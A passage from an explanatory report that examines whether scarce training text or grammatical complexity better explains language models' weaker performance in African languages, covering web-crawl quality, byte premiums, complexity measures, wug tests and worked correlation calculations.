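| Correct, weighted by amount of text | 98.7% | 92.7% |
| Languages under half correct | 11 of 51 | 9 of 48 |

The average error rate falls when languages are weighted by how much text they have, so the errors are concentrated in languages with little text. The figures do not estimate the error rate for a typical African language, because they cover languages from all continents and the team deliberately included the smallest collections. They may also understate the errors, because the volunteers accepted single words and boilerplate as correct, and many used dictionaries to judge languages they did not speak.

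mC4 relied on an identifier trained to recognise 107 languages, while people in Africa speak more than 2,000. If a page is in a language the identifier does not know, the program may assign it to a similar language that it does know. Newer identifiers cover more languages. AfroLID, for instance, covers 517 African ones.

General chatbots cannot yet replace such programs. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o to identify texts in those 517 languages, and it was right 20.6% of the time. That is well above the roughly 0.2% expected from random guessing, but far too inaccurate for sorting a web crawl. Azime and colleagues compiled results from a test with fewer and better-documented languages, on which the best of three models scored 80.0% for African languages and 97.8% for Eastern European ones.

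Filtering can also remove genuine text. Kudugunta and colleagues removed a document if more than 20% of its sentences looked suspicious, and a sentence counted as suspicious if its language label differed from the document's. This removes mislabelled pages, but it may also remove genuine Wolof pages that quote French or that the language identifier often mislabels. The crawl could therefore contain more than 4.5 million characters of Wolof.

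### Religious, repeated and machine-translated text

Text in the right language can still be a narrow sample of it. Kudugunta and colleagues looked at 20 documents in each of the 498 languages and noted significant amounts of Bible text in 141 languages and of material from Jehovah's Witnesses in 37. Missionaries have translated scripture into many languages that have little other writing online, and the translations are long enough to dominate a small collection. A complete English Bible has roughly four million characters, nearly as many as all the Wolof text in MADLAD-400.

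A model that learns a language mainly from scripture is exposed to plenty of grammar but little modern vocabulary. The text may not contain the words a customer would use to ask a bank to freeze an account, one of the requests in the AfroBench intent test. A model can therefore perform quite differently on the same test in two languages, even if each has 10 megabytes of training text.

Repeated text also inflates the measured size of a corpus, because a model learns little from a second copy of a page. The team deleted lines that appeared in more than one document, which removes exact copies but not pages that differ by a few words.

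Machine-translated pages are harder to detect. The filters check for odd sentence lengths, too many capital letters or symbols, and mismatched language labels, so a fluent machine translation into Hausa can pass all of them. Such a page adds Hausa text but may teach a model the translation program's mistakes. The volunteers in the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues did not count machine-translated text separately in OSCAR and mC4, so their results don't show its share. The problem probably grows as translation programs add African languages, because website owners can then publish pages in languages they do not speak.

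### Byte premiums

File size is a misleading measure even when the text is clean. Computers store text as bytes. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, an accented letter two or more, and a character of the Ge'ez script used for Amharic three. Languages also differ in how many characters they need to express the same thing. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, combine both effects in the byte premium, which is the number of bytes a text takes in one language divided by the number its translation takes in English. This converts file sizes into comparable amounts of content:

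English-equivalent size = size in bytes / byte premium

A language with a byte premium of 3 needs three times as many bytes as English to express the same content, so 300 megabytes of its text hold as much content as 100 megabytes of English. Two files of equal size would make the languages look equally well supplied, even though the English file would hold three times as much content.

To estimate the premiums, the team took up to 100,000 translated sentence pairs for each pair of languages in NLLB, a dataset from Meta's translation project. They averaged the ratio of bytes within each pair and then fitted one premium to each of 188 languages. Their results for some African languages are these:

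| Language | Script | Byte premium | English-equivalent of 1,000 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Latin | 1.07 | 935 MB |
| Wolof | Latin | 1.08 | 927 MB |
| Kinyarwanda | Latin | 1.13 | 882 MB |
| Zulu | Latin | 1.16 | 859 MB |
| Hausa | Latin | 1.18 | 850 MB |
| Igbo | Latin | 1.35 | 743 MB |
| Akan | Latin | 1.58 | 635 MB |
| Amharic | Ge'ez | 1.72 | 581 MB |
| Kanuri | Latin | 1.18 | 850 MB |
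| Kanuri | Arabic | 2.50 | 400 MB |

The premium can depend heavily on the script. Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad, has the same grammar in both rows, but its premium is more than twice as high in Arabic script. A high premium therefore doesn't show that a language is complex.

A collection of Yoruba text will also look larger if it is carefully accented than if the same sentences are typed without accents. One example given by Ojo and colleagues, "Sugbon sibesibe, Mama o gbagbo", takes 30 bytes without its accents and at least 41 with them.

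The byte premium can change how languages rank. Amharic has fewer characters in MADLAD-400 than Hausa, 509 million against 630 million. If an Amharic character takes 2.6 bytes on average, allowing for one-byte spaces, the Amharic text is about 1.3 gigabytes. Dividing by Amharic's premium of 1.72 gives the equivalent of about 770 megabytes of English, compared with about 535 for Hausa, so by this estimate Amharic has more content. Counting tokens would not solve this, since the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer.

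Some premiums in the list are unreliable. Irish has a premium of 1.97 and Scottish Gaelic 0.99, although they are closely related and use the same alphabet, probably because some sentence pairs in NLLB are not real translations of each other. Premiums from NLLB still correlate at 0.92 with those from FLORES, a much smaller set of professional translations, so most are probably close to correct. A small sample is enough to check a doubtful figure, since premiums from only 100 lines per language pair correlated at 0.955 with those from the full data.

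It is less certain that the correction improves predictions of accuracy. Arnett and colleagues tested this on ten models whose developers disclosed their training mixtures. Corrected amounts predicted benchmark scores better than raw ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Swahili was the only sub-Saharan language in the test. The correction is still worth making when two languages have similar amounts of text, or when one uses a non-Latin script. It barely affects a comparison of Swahili with Wolof, because their premiums are almost the same.

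### Variety

Variety is the range of topics, genres and dialects in a language's text and, for labelled data, the range of tasks. Studies measure it much less often than size, although the Bible figures suggest it differs just as widely between languages.

The number of documents gives a rough upper limit. The cleaned Wolof text comes from 871 documents, so it cannot cover many subjects in depth. A better measure sorts the text into categories and calculates how evenly it is spread. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of text in each genre, the effective number of genres is

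N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A collection split equally among scripture, news, fiction and conversation has an N of 4. One that is 90% scripture and 10% news has an N of about 1.4, so it is only slightly more varied than pure scripture. The same formula works for topics or websites. For websites, a low N means a few sites supply most of the text.

Someone still has to sort the text into categories. A language model can do much of the sorting by topic. GPT-4o correctly named a sentence's topic 83% of the time in the African languages of AfroBench-Lite. Genre is easier to infer from the website where a text appeared than from its words.

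Dialects are the hardest to measure, because most collections do not label them. MADLAD-400 has a single label for Oromo, whereas FLORES tests West Central Oromo. Researchers who relate the two cannot tell how much of MADLAD-400's 89 million characters of Oromo is in the variety FLORES tests.

### Labelled datasets and language policy

Pretraining text is ordinary writing, while a labelled dataset pairs examples with correct answers. For example, it might contain tweets that people have marked as positive or negative. Researchers use labelled data to test models or to train them for a particular task. "Data scarcity" can refer to a shortage of either kind, and the two shortages do not always affect the same languages.

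Adebara and colleagues counted labelled data. They combined 30 public datasets into Sahara, a benchmark that covers 517 African languages and 16 tasks. Only 45 of the languages appear in more than one dataset. The other 472 appear only in a language identification dataset, so Sahara cannot test whether a model can answer questions or summarise articles in them.

Amharic has the most labelled datasets, with 11, followed by Yoruba with ten and Hausa with nine. Yoruba has more datasets than Swahili but only a tenth as much web text, so a count of labelled datasets would be a poor proxy for the amount of pretraining text. The count probably reflects where researchers have been active. Many of the datasets are translated from English or French, so they add examples but not much that speakers themselves would write.

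Labelled data can greatly improve performance on the tasks it covers. In results from Ojo and colleagues, specialised models trained on labelled examples averaged 70.4 on the tasks that had them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.9 on the same tasks from instructions alone. But a few thousand labelled examples cannot replace pretraining text, because they contain too little of the language for a model to learn it from scratch.

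Adebara and colleagues argue that government policy is a main cause of the shortage. Most African states conduct official business in English, French or Portuguese. In Nigeria, only three of 512 indigenous languages have regional recognition, and in Tanzania, Swahili is the only one of 118 with official status. Schools that teach in an indigenous language usually do so only in the early years. Major newspapers and government publications therefore appear mostly in the former colonial languages, and little writing in other languages reaches the web. Official recognition may change little by itself. Swahili is an official language of the African Union, but the Union still publishes its website and documents in English and French.

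The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly a correlation. The 45 languages with several datasets generally have official status or a very large share of their country's speakers, and the study does not separate these two factors. Comparing languages within one country helps a little. Amharic, long the official language of Ethiopia, has about 1.5 times as many speakers as Oromo but nearly six times as much text in MADLAD-400. Policy may explain part of that difference, though Amharic also has a much older written tradition. South Ndebele has official status in South Africa but only 1.5 million characters of text, a third as many as Wolof.

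The policy argument is about why text is scarce, so it is compatible with the view that scarcity lowers accuracy. It also affects which remedies are likely to work. If people rarely write Oromo in offices, universities and newspapers, better web crawling will yield only a limited amount of it, and very little about law or science.

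## Measuring how complex a language is

Testing whether complex grammar explains the worse results requires a measure of complexity. In 1958 the linguist Charles Hockett suggested that all languages are about equally complex overall, because simplicity in one part of the grammar makes up for complexity in another. *On the Complexity and Typology of Inflectional Morphological Systems* (Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues, 2018) calls this idea controversial, since languages such as Riau Indonesian seem simple in both word formation and sentence structure. There is no common unit for adding up word endings, tones and sentence patterns, so each study picks one or two measures, usually of word formation.

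### How many forms, and how predictable

Enumerative complexity is the number of forms a word can take, averaged over many words of the same kind. An English verb has four or five forms, depending on whether one counts the past tense and past participle separately (*sang*, *sung*). A verb in Archi, a language of the Caucasus, has thousands.

Integrative complexity is how hard it is to predict one form of a word from another. The linguists Farrell Ackerman and Robert Malouf measure it with conditional entropy:

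H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y)

Here Y is the form a learner knows and X is the form to predict. The result is 0 if Y always determines X, and 1 bit if Y leaves two equally likely options. In an analysis of Greek nouns that Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues reproduce, three noun classes take *-a* in the accusative plural. In the nominative singular, two of them have no ending and one has *-o*. For a learner who knows only the *-a*, the odds are therefore 2 to 1 that the nominative singular has no ending, which is 0.92 bits of uncertainty. Ackerman and Malouf average these values over all pairs of forms.

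This average has two weaknesses. It depends on the linguist's analysis: the English plural has an entropy of 1.56 bits if its three pronunciations are separate endings, and 0 if they are one ending that changes by regular sound rules. It also counts predictions that no learner needs to make. German *Händen* ("hands", dative) is hard to predict from *Hand* but easy from *Hände*. Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict each form from the most helpful other form and measured its error on words it had not seen. Some of their results for verbs are these:

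| Language | Forms per verb | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.27 |
| Norwegian (Bokmål) | 5 | 2.12 |
| German | 29 | 0.32 |
| Hungarian | 59 | 0.04 |
| Turkish | 120 | 0.65 |

(The noun and verb headings in the original table appear to be swapped, since it gives English nouns five forms and English verbs two.)

None of the 36 languages studied had both very many word forms and very unpredictable ones, and fewer than 5% of random shuffles of the scores left that combination as empty. The choice of measure can therefore reverse a ranking. Hungarian verbs look far more complex than Norwegian ones by number of forms, but far simpler by predictability. The number of forms should matter for a language model if the difficulty is that each form is rare, while predictability should matter if the difficulty comes from exceptions the model has to memorise.

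The method needs at least 500 words per language with all their forms listed. The sample includes Arabic but no language from sub-Saharan Africa. *What do complexity measures measure?* (2022) describes a way to approximate both quantities from text by counting the grammatical features that occur in it and training a program to link forms to functions. Someone must still annotate the text with those features.

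### Vocabulary variety, labels and Grambank scores

Vocabulary variety is much easier to measure. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. ("Token" here means a word in running text, not a tokenizer's unit.) Word entropy, −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), is a related measure, where p(w) is word w's share of the text. Both tend to rise with the number of forms each word has, because *walk* and *walked* count as different words. But they also rise when a writer covers more topics, and the ratio falls as a text gets longer, so comparing languages requires translations of the same text. Fertility, the number of tokens a tokenizer produces per word, is sometimes treated as a similar measure, but it changes with the tokenizer, so it cannot be a property of the language.

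Linguists label a language agglutinative, fusional or isolating by trying to divide its words into parts that each have one meaning. These labels do not rank languages, and a number can better describe languages that fall between them. One such number, informational fusion, is calculated by training a neural network on every form of a word except those with a particular combination of meanings, such as plural and past, then testing how well it predicts the missing forms. According to *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication* (2026), the network must be retrained for each combination, which takes too much computation for a large set of languages.

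Grambank, a database that Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity*, allows comparisons on a larger scale. Its contributors read published grammars and record which features each language has. Shcherbakova, Michaelis and colleagues (2023), in *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages*, turned these records into two scores for 1,291 languages:

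- Fusion is the share of listed grammatical markers that the language attaches to words, as English attaches *-s* for the plural.
- Informativity is the share of listed distinctions that speakers have to express, whether by an attached marker or a separate word.

Māori marks the plural with a separate word, so it gets a point for informativity but none for fusion. English gets both points and Vietnamese gets neither. The informativity score leaves out distinctions that nearly all languages make, such as negation. In practice, fusion scores range from 0 to 0.70 and informativity scores from 0.10 to 0.66, with the Nigerian language Jukun lowest on informativity.

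West Africa is one of the world's two main areas of low fusion, while most languages of southern Africa score high. Shared ancestry accounts for 92% of the variation in fusion, so results from ten Bantu languages are far from independent evidence on whether fusion affects accuracy. Even so, the fusion scores of Southern Sotho and Tsonga, both southern Bantu languages, are about two standard deviations apart. Part of that difference may come from how linguists described the two languages because, as Shcherbakova and colleagues acknowledge, linguists can disagree about when a marker is attached.

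### One sentence in Swahili and Yoruba

Swahili expresses "we will not see them" in one word, *hatutawaona*. Its parts are *ha-* ("not"), *-tu-* ("we"), *-ta-* (future), *-wa-* ("them"), *-on-* ("see") and *-a*, a vowel that ends most verbs. In Yoruba, the same sentence is *A kò ní rí wọn*, with separate words for "we", "not", the future, "see" and "them".

Swahili is far more complex than Yoruba when measured by number of forms. Six subjects, three tenses and a choice of positive or negative give 36 forms of the Swahili verb for "see", and about a dozen possible object prefixes bring the total to several hundred. The Yoruba verb stays *rí* in all these cases.

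Swahili and Yoruba are almost equally complex when measured by how hard it is to predict one form of a word from another. Yoruba has no inflected forms to predict, and Swahili verbs follow regular patterns. Anyone who knows *tutaona* ("we will see") can form *hatutaona* ("we will not see"). "I will not see" is *sitaona*, where *si-* combines "not" and "I". This is more fusional than agglutinative, but it works the same way for every verb, so a learner needs to meet it only once. Swahili nouns are less regular than its verbs. For example, *mtu* ("person") becomes *watu* in the plural, but *mti* ("tree") becomes *miti*.

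The type-token ratio measures vocabulary variety by dividing the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. In Swahili, "We will see them. We will not see them." is *Tutawaona. Hatutawaona*, which has two words, both different, so the ratio is 1. In Yoruba it is *A ó rí wọn. A kò ní rí wọn*, which has nine words, six of them different, so the ratio is 0.67. A real comparison needs a much longer text, but Swahili should still have the higher ratio.

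The table shows the measures for these examples. The Grambank rows show the results of applying the scoring rules to the one sentence, not the languages' overall scores.

| Measure | Swahili | Yoruba | More complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of "see" | Several hundred | 1 | Swahili |
| Unpredictability of verb forms | Near zero | Zero | About equal |
| Type-token ratio | 1 | 0.67 | Swahili |
| Fusion (subject, negation, future, object) | 4 of 4 attached | 0 of 4 attached | Swahili |
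| Informativity | Future marked | Future marked | Equal |
| Tones that distinguish words | None | 3 | Yoruba |

Swahili should therefore be harder for models than Yoruba if complexity is measured by the number of forms, but almost equally hard if it is measured by predictability. Models do better in Swahili, but Swahili also has ten times as much web text, so this pair of languages alone cannot show whether either measure is right.

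### Tone, spelling and dialect

Yoruba uses pitch to distinguish words. *Ọkọ* means "husband", *ọkọ́* "hoe" and *ọkọ̀* "vehicle". Tone can also mark grammatical person, so *o lọ* means "you went" and *ó lọ* means "he or she went". None of the measures of word formation above would count these differences in tone between separate words. Complexity in one part of a language may also accompany simplicity in another. *Linguistic correlates of societal variation* describes a tendency for languages of large, open societies to have more complex sentence structure but simpler word formation and sound systems.

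A model trained on text receives tone only as written marks. Yoruba spelling marks high and low tone, but many writers leave these marks out, often together with the dots under vowels. The example sentence then becomes *A ko ni ri won*, where *ri* could be *rí* ("see") or *rì* ("sink"). Without the marks, the text may be easier to predict because there are fewer distinctions to get right, but it is harder to interpret. Zulu, Hausa and Kinyarwanda also have tone, but their ordinary spelling does not mark it.

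Inconsistent marking probably does more harm than consistent omission, because it splits a word into several spellings and leaves the model fewer examples of each. Shani and colleagues describe this problem for Arabic and Hebrew, where marks are also optional, and for languages with unsettled spelling. Even fully marked words that look identical can be stored differently, because computers have more than one way to encode a letter such as *ọ́*. Spelling habits also distort the type-token ratio, which falls if every writer omits the marks, since the words for "husband", "hoe" and "vehicle" are then counted as one, and rises if only some do.

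Spacing conventions have a similar effect. "I love them" is *ngiyabathanda* in Zulu and *ke a ba rata* in Northern Sotho. The two languages build the verb in much the same way, but Zulu spelling joins the parts and Northern Sotho spelling separates them. Any measure that counts written words will make Zulu look more complex.

A language's complexity score depends on which dialect is measured. Grambank's *Language Swahili* page lists one source, a 1947 grammar, and Congo Swahili has a separate entry, *Language Congo Swahili*. In Uganda, some Swahili speakers use independent words for negation, subjects and objects where the standard language uses prefixes. Their Swahili would score lower on fusion, but a collection of web text may give both varieties the same label.

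If an editor could remove a difficulty by rewriting the text without changing how the language is spoken, the difficulty comes from the writing and not the language. Missing tone marks and inconsistent spelling or word spacing are difficulties of this kind, while tone itself and real differences between dialects are part of the language. So when a model does worse on Yoruba because the tone marks are inconsistent, the problem is data quality, and better-edited text could help. This is a form of data scarcity, even though the marks are needed because Yoruba is tonal.

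### Tests with invented words

Researchers use wug tests to find out whether a language's complexity or the amount of training data better explains how well language models learn its word formation. The tests follow a 1958 study in which the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a picture of a creature called a "wug", then a picture of two, and asked them to complete "There are two ...". A child who says "wugs" must know the plural rule, because the word is invented and the child can't have memorised it.

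In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked for the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. They made the nouns, such as *sottle*, by changing the first consonant of real ones. They tested six models (ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek, Mistral and BERT) and 40 native speakers of each language.

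| Language | Speakers | Complexity (mean of fusion and informativity) | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 84.8% |
| Spanish | 488 million | 0.41 | 95.7% |
| Catalan | 8 million | 0.42 | 90.9% |
| Greek | 12 million | 0.49 | 94.8% |

BERT, an older model that fills blanks from a fixed vocabulary, failed almost completely. The other five models did about as well as people overall and better than people in English. Their accuracy was highest in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. The number of speakers predicted accuracy better than the complexity score did, and the team concluded that the amount of training data matters more than grammar.

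The design gives this conclusion little support. If complexity determines performance, models should do best in English, followed by Spanish, Catalan and Greek. If the number of speakers determines it, the order should be English, Spanish, Greek, Catalan. These predictions differ only in the order of Greek and Catalan. Models did better in Greek, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Both predictions also put English first, but models did not do best in English. Pantelidou and colleagues suggest that some of the English items invited irregular plurals, such as *sungi* for *sungus*.

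The statistical comparison is weaker than it looks because its roughly 600 answers come from only four languages. The study's best-fitting model included the number of speakers, complexity and the interaction between them. With a baseline, that makes four adjustable numbers, enough to match almost any set of averages for four languages.

Spanish and Catalan provide better evidence. Their complexity scores are almost identical, yet models did significantly worse in Catalan (p = 0.0006). The score therefore misses something important, which could be the amount of text or the spelling. Some Catalan nouns change a consonant in the plural (*fronja* becomes *fronges*, and *claça* becomes *claces*), and models often failed to make this change. The score covers grammar in general, but not spelling or how regular plurals are.

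The study also uses the number of speakers as a proxy for the amount of training text, though it notes that Basque, with about 800,000 speakers, has six times as many Wikipedia articles as Swahili, with 150 million. It tested no African languages and no agglutinative ones, so its result cannot be extended to Swahili or Zulu.

Earlier wug tests reached different conclusions. The table shows the best and worst languages in two of them.

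| Study | Models | Languages | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weissweiler and colleagues (2023) | GPT-3.5 | English, German, Tamil, Turkish | German, 89% | Tamil, 43% |
| Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | French, German, Portuguese, Romanian, Spanish, Vietnamese | Vietnamese, 89% | Romanian, 60.5% |

Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, found that ChatGPT did better in German than in English (83%), although German has eight ways to form a plural and none covers most nouns. They concluded that something other than complexity must affect performance. But the German task was to form plurals, while the English and Tamil tasks were to form past tenses. Also, in every language but Turkish, an answer counted as correct if it matched any of the five most common human answers, which raises scores most where people disagree.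 When only the most common answer counted, German accuracy fell to about 62% with one of the prompts.

Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024) found that accuracy fell as what they call integrative complexity rose (p = 0.019), while a language's share of the training data had no detectable effect (p = 0.59). Their paper is titled *Morphology Matters*, as is the one by Park, Steimel and colleagues. Pantelidou's team reached the opposite conclusion, and a summary table in their later study reports the 2024 finding the wrong way round. However, Dang, Raviv and Galke measured complexity by the entropy of words in a text, which captures vocabulary variety and not how predictable a word's forms are.

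The result also depends heavily on Vietnamese, which has the lowest complexity score and the smallest share of training data. Vietnamese words do not change form, so a model can often answer correctly by repeating the invented word. With the two models' scores averaged, the correlation between complexity and accuracy is −0.92 across the six languages. Without Vietnamese it is −0.49, which could easily arise by chance with five languages. The test also had only 23 questions per language, which *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) criticises as very small.

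A wug test that compared Swahili with Yoruba would have the same flaw, because an invented Yoruba verb would not change either. It would be better to compare Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Zulu, because all three build verbs from similar strings of prefixes, but Swahili has about three times as much web text as Kinyarwanda and nine times as much as Zulu. If models formed invented verbs equally well in all three, the amount of text would probably not be limiting this skill. If models were less accurate in the languages with less text, scarce data would be the more likely cause, provided that native speakers found the three sets of questions equally easy.

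## Correlating training data with accuracy

If a shortage of text lowers accuracy, a model should score higher in languages with more text. A correlation coefficient measures how consistently scores rise with the amount of text. The coefficient is 1 if more text always goes with a higher score, 0 if there is no tendency either way, and −1 if more text always goes with a lower score.

### Setting up the calculation

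The researcher first chooses a set of languages, a model, a test and a proxy for the amount of training text. The proxy limits which languages the study can include. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a study of continued pretraining for African languages, combines three web collections. Only one of them contains text in Umbundu, an Angolan language, with 540,735 tokens. A study that used either of the others as its proxy would have to drop Umbundu or count it as having no text.

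Many researchers then divide each score by the model's English score. With one model and one test, this doesn't change the correlation, because it divides every score by the same number. Correcting for guessing doesn't change it either, for a similar reason. Both steps matter when a researcher averages several tests, because they change how much each test counts toward the average.

Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line. If x is the amount of text, y is the score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

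r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

If researchers calculate r from raw amounts of text, one language with far more text than the rest can largely determine the result, so they usually take the logarithm of each amount first.

Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the languages. The researcher ranks them by text and again by score. If d is the difference between a language's two ranks and n is the number of languages, then

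ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's coefficient is the safer choice when the proxy for training data probably ranks the languages correctly but gets the amounts wrong, as with undisclosed training data. But it treats all steps in rank as equal. Swahili has three times as much web text as Kinyarwanda, and Zulu has 8% more than Yoruba, but each pair is one or two ranks apart. Pearson's coefficient, calculated with the logarithm of the amount of text, is better when the amounts are reliable. The same calculation also gives a slope, which is the difference in accuracy points associated with ten times as much text.

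### Two published correlations

Ojo and colleagues plotted the AfroBench-Lite scores of five models against the amount of text for each language in MADLAD-400. They report that scores in the 14 African languages rise with the amount of text, with Swahili highest and Wolof lowest. They don't give a correlation coefficient, so their evidence is the trend visible in the plot and these two extreme cases.

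Azime and colleagues correlated GPT-4o's scores in the same 14 languages with the amount of text in each language in FineWeb2, both relative to English. Spearman's coefficient was 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation. They call this "partial support" for the idea that models do worse in languages with less text, but advise caution because there are so few languages.

A confidence interval shows how much caution is needed. Coefficients cannot exceed 1, so their errors are lopsided near that limit. Fisher's transformation converts ρ to a scale on which the errors are roughly symmetrical:

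z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), with a standard error of about √(1.06/(n − 3))

For topic classification, z is ½ ln(1.85/0.15), or 1.26. With 14 languages, the standard error is √(1.06/11), or 0.31, so the 95% interval for z is 0.65 to 1.86. Converting these limits back gives an interval for ρ of 0.57 to 0.95. For translation, the interval for ρ is 0.15 to 0.88.

Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain either correlation, but the link between text and translation scores could be anywhere from weak to very strong. The difference between the two correlations is also too small to conclude that text matters more for topic classification than for translation. The two values of z differ by 0.50, which would be only about 1.1 standard errors if the two results were independent.

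The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes the 14 languages are independent, and eight of them are Bantu languages with much in common. If the coefficients stayed the same across all 57 African languages in FLORES-200, the intervals would narrow to 0.75–0.91 and 0.45–0.78.

### A worked example

Ojo and colleagues present their scores for individual languages only in charts. *IrokoBench* (2024) gives exact scores for one of their seven tests, the school maths problems of AfriMGSM. The table pairs GPT-4 Turbo's scores from one of the prompts with the amount of text in MADLAD-400 that Ojo and colleagues list for each language. Rank 1 is the most text or the highest score, and languages with equal scores share the average of their ranks.

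| Language | Text (MB) | Text rank | Score (%) | Score rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 2,400 | 1 | 77.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kinyarwanda | 759 | 2 | 58.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| Hausa | 630 | 3 | 64.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Amharic | 509 | 4 | 40.4 | 12 | −8 | 64 |
| Xhosa | 287 | 5 | 49.6 | 8 | −3 | 9 |
| Shona | 266 | 6 | 58.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Zulu | 257 | 7 | 52.4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
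| Igbo | 251 | 8 | 48.4 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 239 | 9 | 56.8 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Southern Sotho | 227 | 10 | 56.4 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Oromo | 88 | 11 | 47.6 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Luganda | 48 | 12 | 46.0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Lingala | 22 | 13 | 38.8 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Wolof | 5 | 14 | 9.6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 117.5, and n(n² − 1) is 14 × 195, or 2,730. So ρ = 1 − (6 × 117.5)/2,730 = 0.74, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.92.

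Small changes to the calculation have a noticeable effect:

| Change | ρ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Leave out Swahili | 0.68 |
| Leave out Wolof | 0.68 |
| Leave out both | 0.59 |
| Leave out Amharic | 0.88 |
| Use the scores from another prompt | 0.66 |
| Rank Amharic by content instead of characters | 0.66 |
| Move Lingala above Oromo in text | 0.72 |

Swahili and Wolof each have the same rank in both lists, so they add nothing to the sum of d². Leaving one out reduces n but not the sum, so the coefficient falls. With both left out, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.87, so the remaining 12 languages are only weak evidence of a link. Adding English, which ranks first in both text and score, raises ρ to 0.79 but adds no information about African languages.

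The same calculation applies to the coefficients from Azime and colleagues, because Swahili had the most text and the best score on both of their tests. Removing Swahili would lower the coefficients from 0.85 to 0.81 and from 0.64 to 0.55. With the remaining 13 languages, the confidence interval for 0.55 just includes zero.

The last two changes in the table involve doubtful figures for the amount of text. The 509 listed for Amharic appears to be millions of characters, not megabytes. The earlier estimate treats the Amharic text as equivalent in content to about 770 megabytes of English. Using that figure moves Amharic from fourth to second and makes its low score more surprising. The 22 megabytes listed for Lingala may be a misprint, since Ojo and colleagues place the language between Southern Sotho and Oromo in a chart that otherwise runs from most text to least.

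Pearson's coefficient for the same data is 0.65 with raw megabytes and 0.88 with their logarithms. The second figure is higher than Spearman's 0.74 partly because six languages, from Xhosa to Southern Sotho, have between 227 and 287 megabytes. These amounts are nearly equal on the log scale, but Spearman's coefficient gives them six different ranks, and every mismatch with their accuracy ranks lowers it.

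The best-fit line for accuracy against the logarithm of text size rises by 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in text, or by 15 without Wolof. English has about 9 million megabytes of text, and the line would reach an impossible 143% if extended that far. Accuracy must level off somewhere between Swahili and English, so a slope fitted only to African languages is a poor guide to how much of the gap to English comes from data.

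### Why Amharic does badly in translation

Azime and colleagues calculated their coefficients from GPT-4o's results, but the two languages they point out as not fitting the pattern come from Gemini 2.0 Flash's results. Amharic scored close to English in topic classification, among the best of the African languages, but its score fell sharply in translation. Yoruba's translation score was about as low as Wolof's, although Yoruba has roughly 50 times as much text in MADLAD-400.

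For Amharic, they suggest that the tokenizer handles the Ge'ez script badly. This is conjecture, because they did not count Amharic tokens or compare tokenizers. Testing it would require changing the tokenizer while keeping the training text the same.

Results from another dataset, *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), help narrow down the possible causes. It contains documents translated between English and five African languages, and includes scores for GPT-4o and a small version of NLLB, Meta's translation model. The scores use BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the words and short phrases in a translation match those in a human one. For GPT-4o, the table gives the best of three results.

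| Language | GPT-4o, from English | NLLB, from English | GPT-4o, into English | NLLB, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 51.4 | 42.0 | 52.5 | 45.7 |
| Hausa | 26.8 | 26.5 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| Amharic | 9.5 | 18.4 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Zulu | 22.2 | 19.6 | 46.9 | 42.2 |
| Yoruba | 7.8 | 10.9 | 36.9 | 32.4 |

When translating from English, GPT-4o scores less than half as high in Amharic as in Zulu, but NLLB scores almost the same in both. Much of the Amharic problem must therefore come from GPT-4o and not from the language. GPT-4o's tokenizer could explain the difference between the models, but so could the amount of Amharic in its training data or the translated sentences used to train NLLB.

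The scoring method may also be partly responsible. Google's 7.2-billion-parameter translation model, trained on MADLAD-400, has nearly equal BLEU scores when translating into Amharic (10.5) and Zulu (12.2). On chrF, which measures matching characters, it scores 39.8 in Amharic and 61.9 in Zulu. A Ge'ez character usually stands for a consonant and a vowel together, so one wrong vowel makes the whole character count as wrong, whereas in Zulu the consonant would still match. BLEU is biased against Zulu instead, because it matches whole words and Zulu words are long. AfroBench uses a version of chrF, which probably makes Amharic look worse than it is. When the same model translates into English, so that the output is spelled the same way for both languages, its chrF scores are 71.5 from Amharic and 72.8 from Zulu.

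GPT-4 Turbo also did badly in Amharic in the maths example, but its score depended heavily on the prompt. It solved 7.6% of the Amharic problems with one prompt and 40.4% with another. The same change of prompt raised its Hausa score only from 56.0% to 64.4%. The low Amharic score with the first prompt therefore doesn't measure how well the model knows Amharic.

### Why Yoruba does badly in translation

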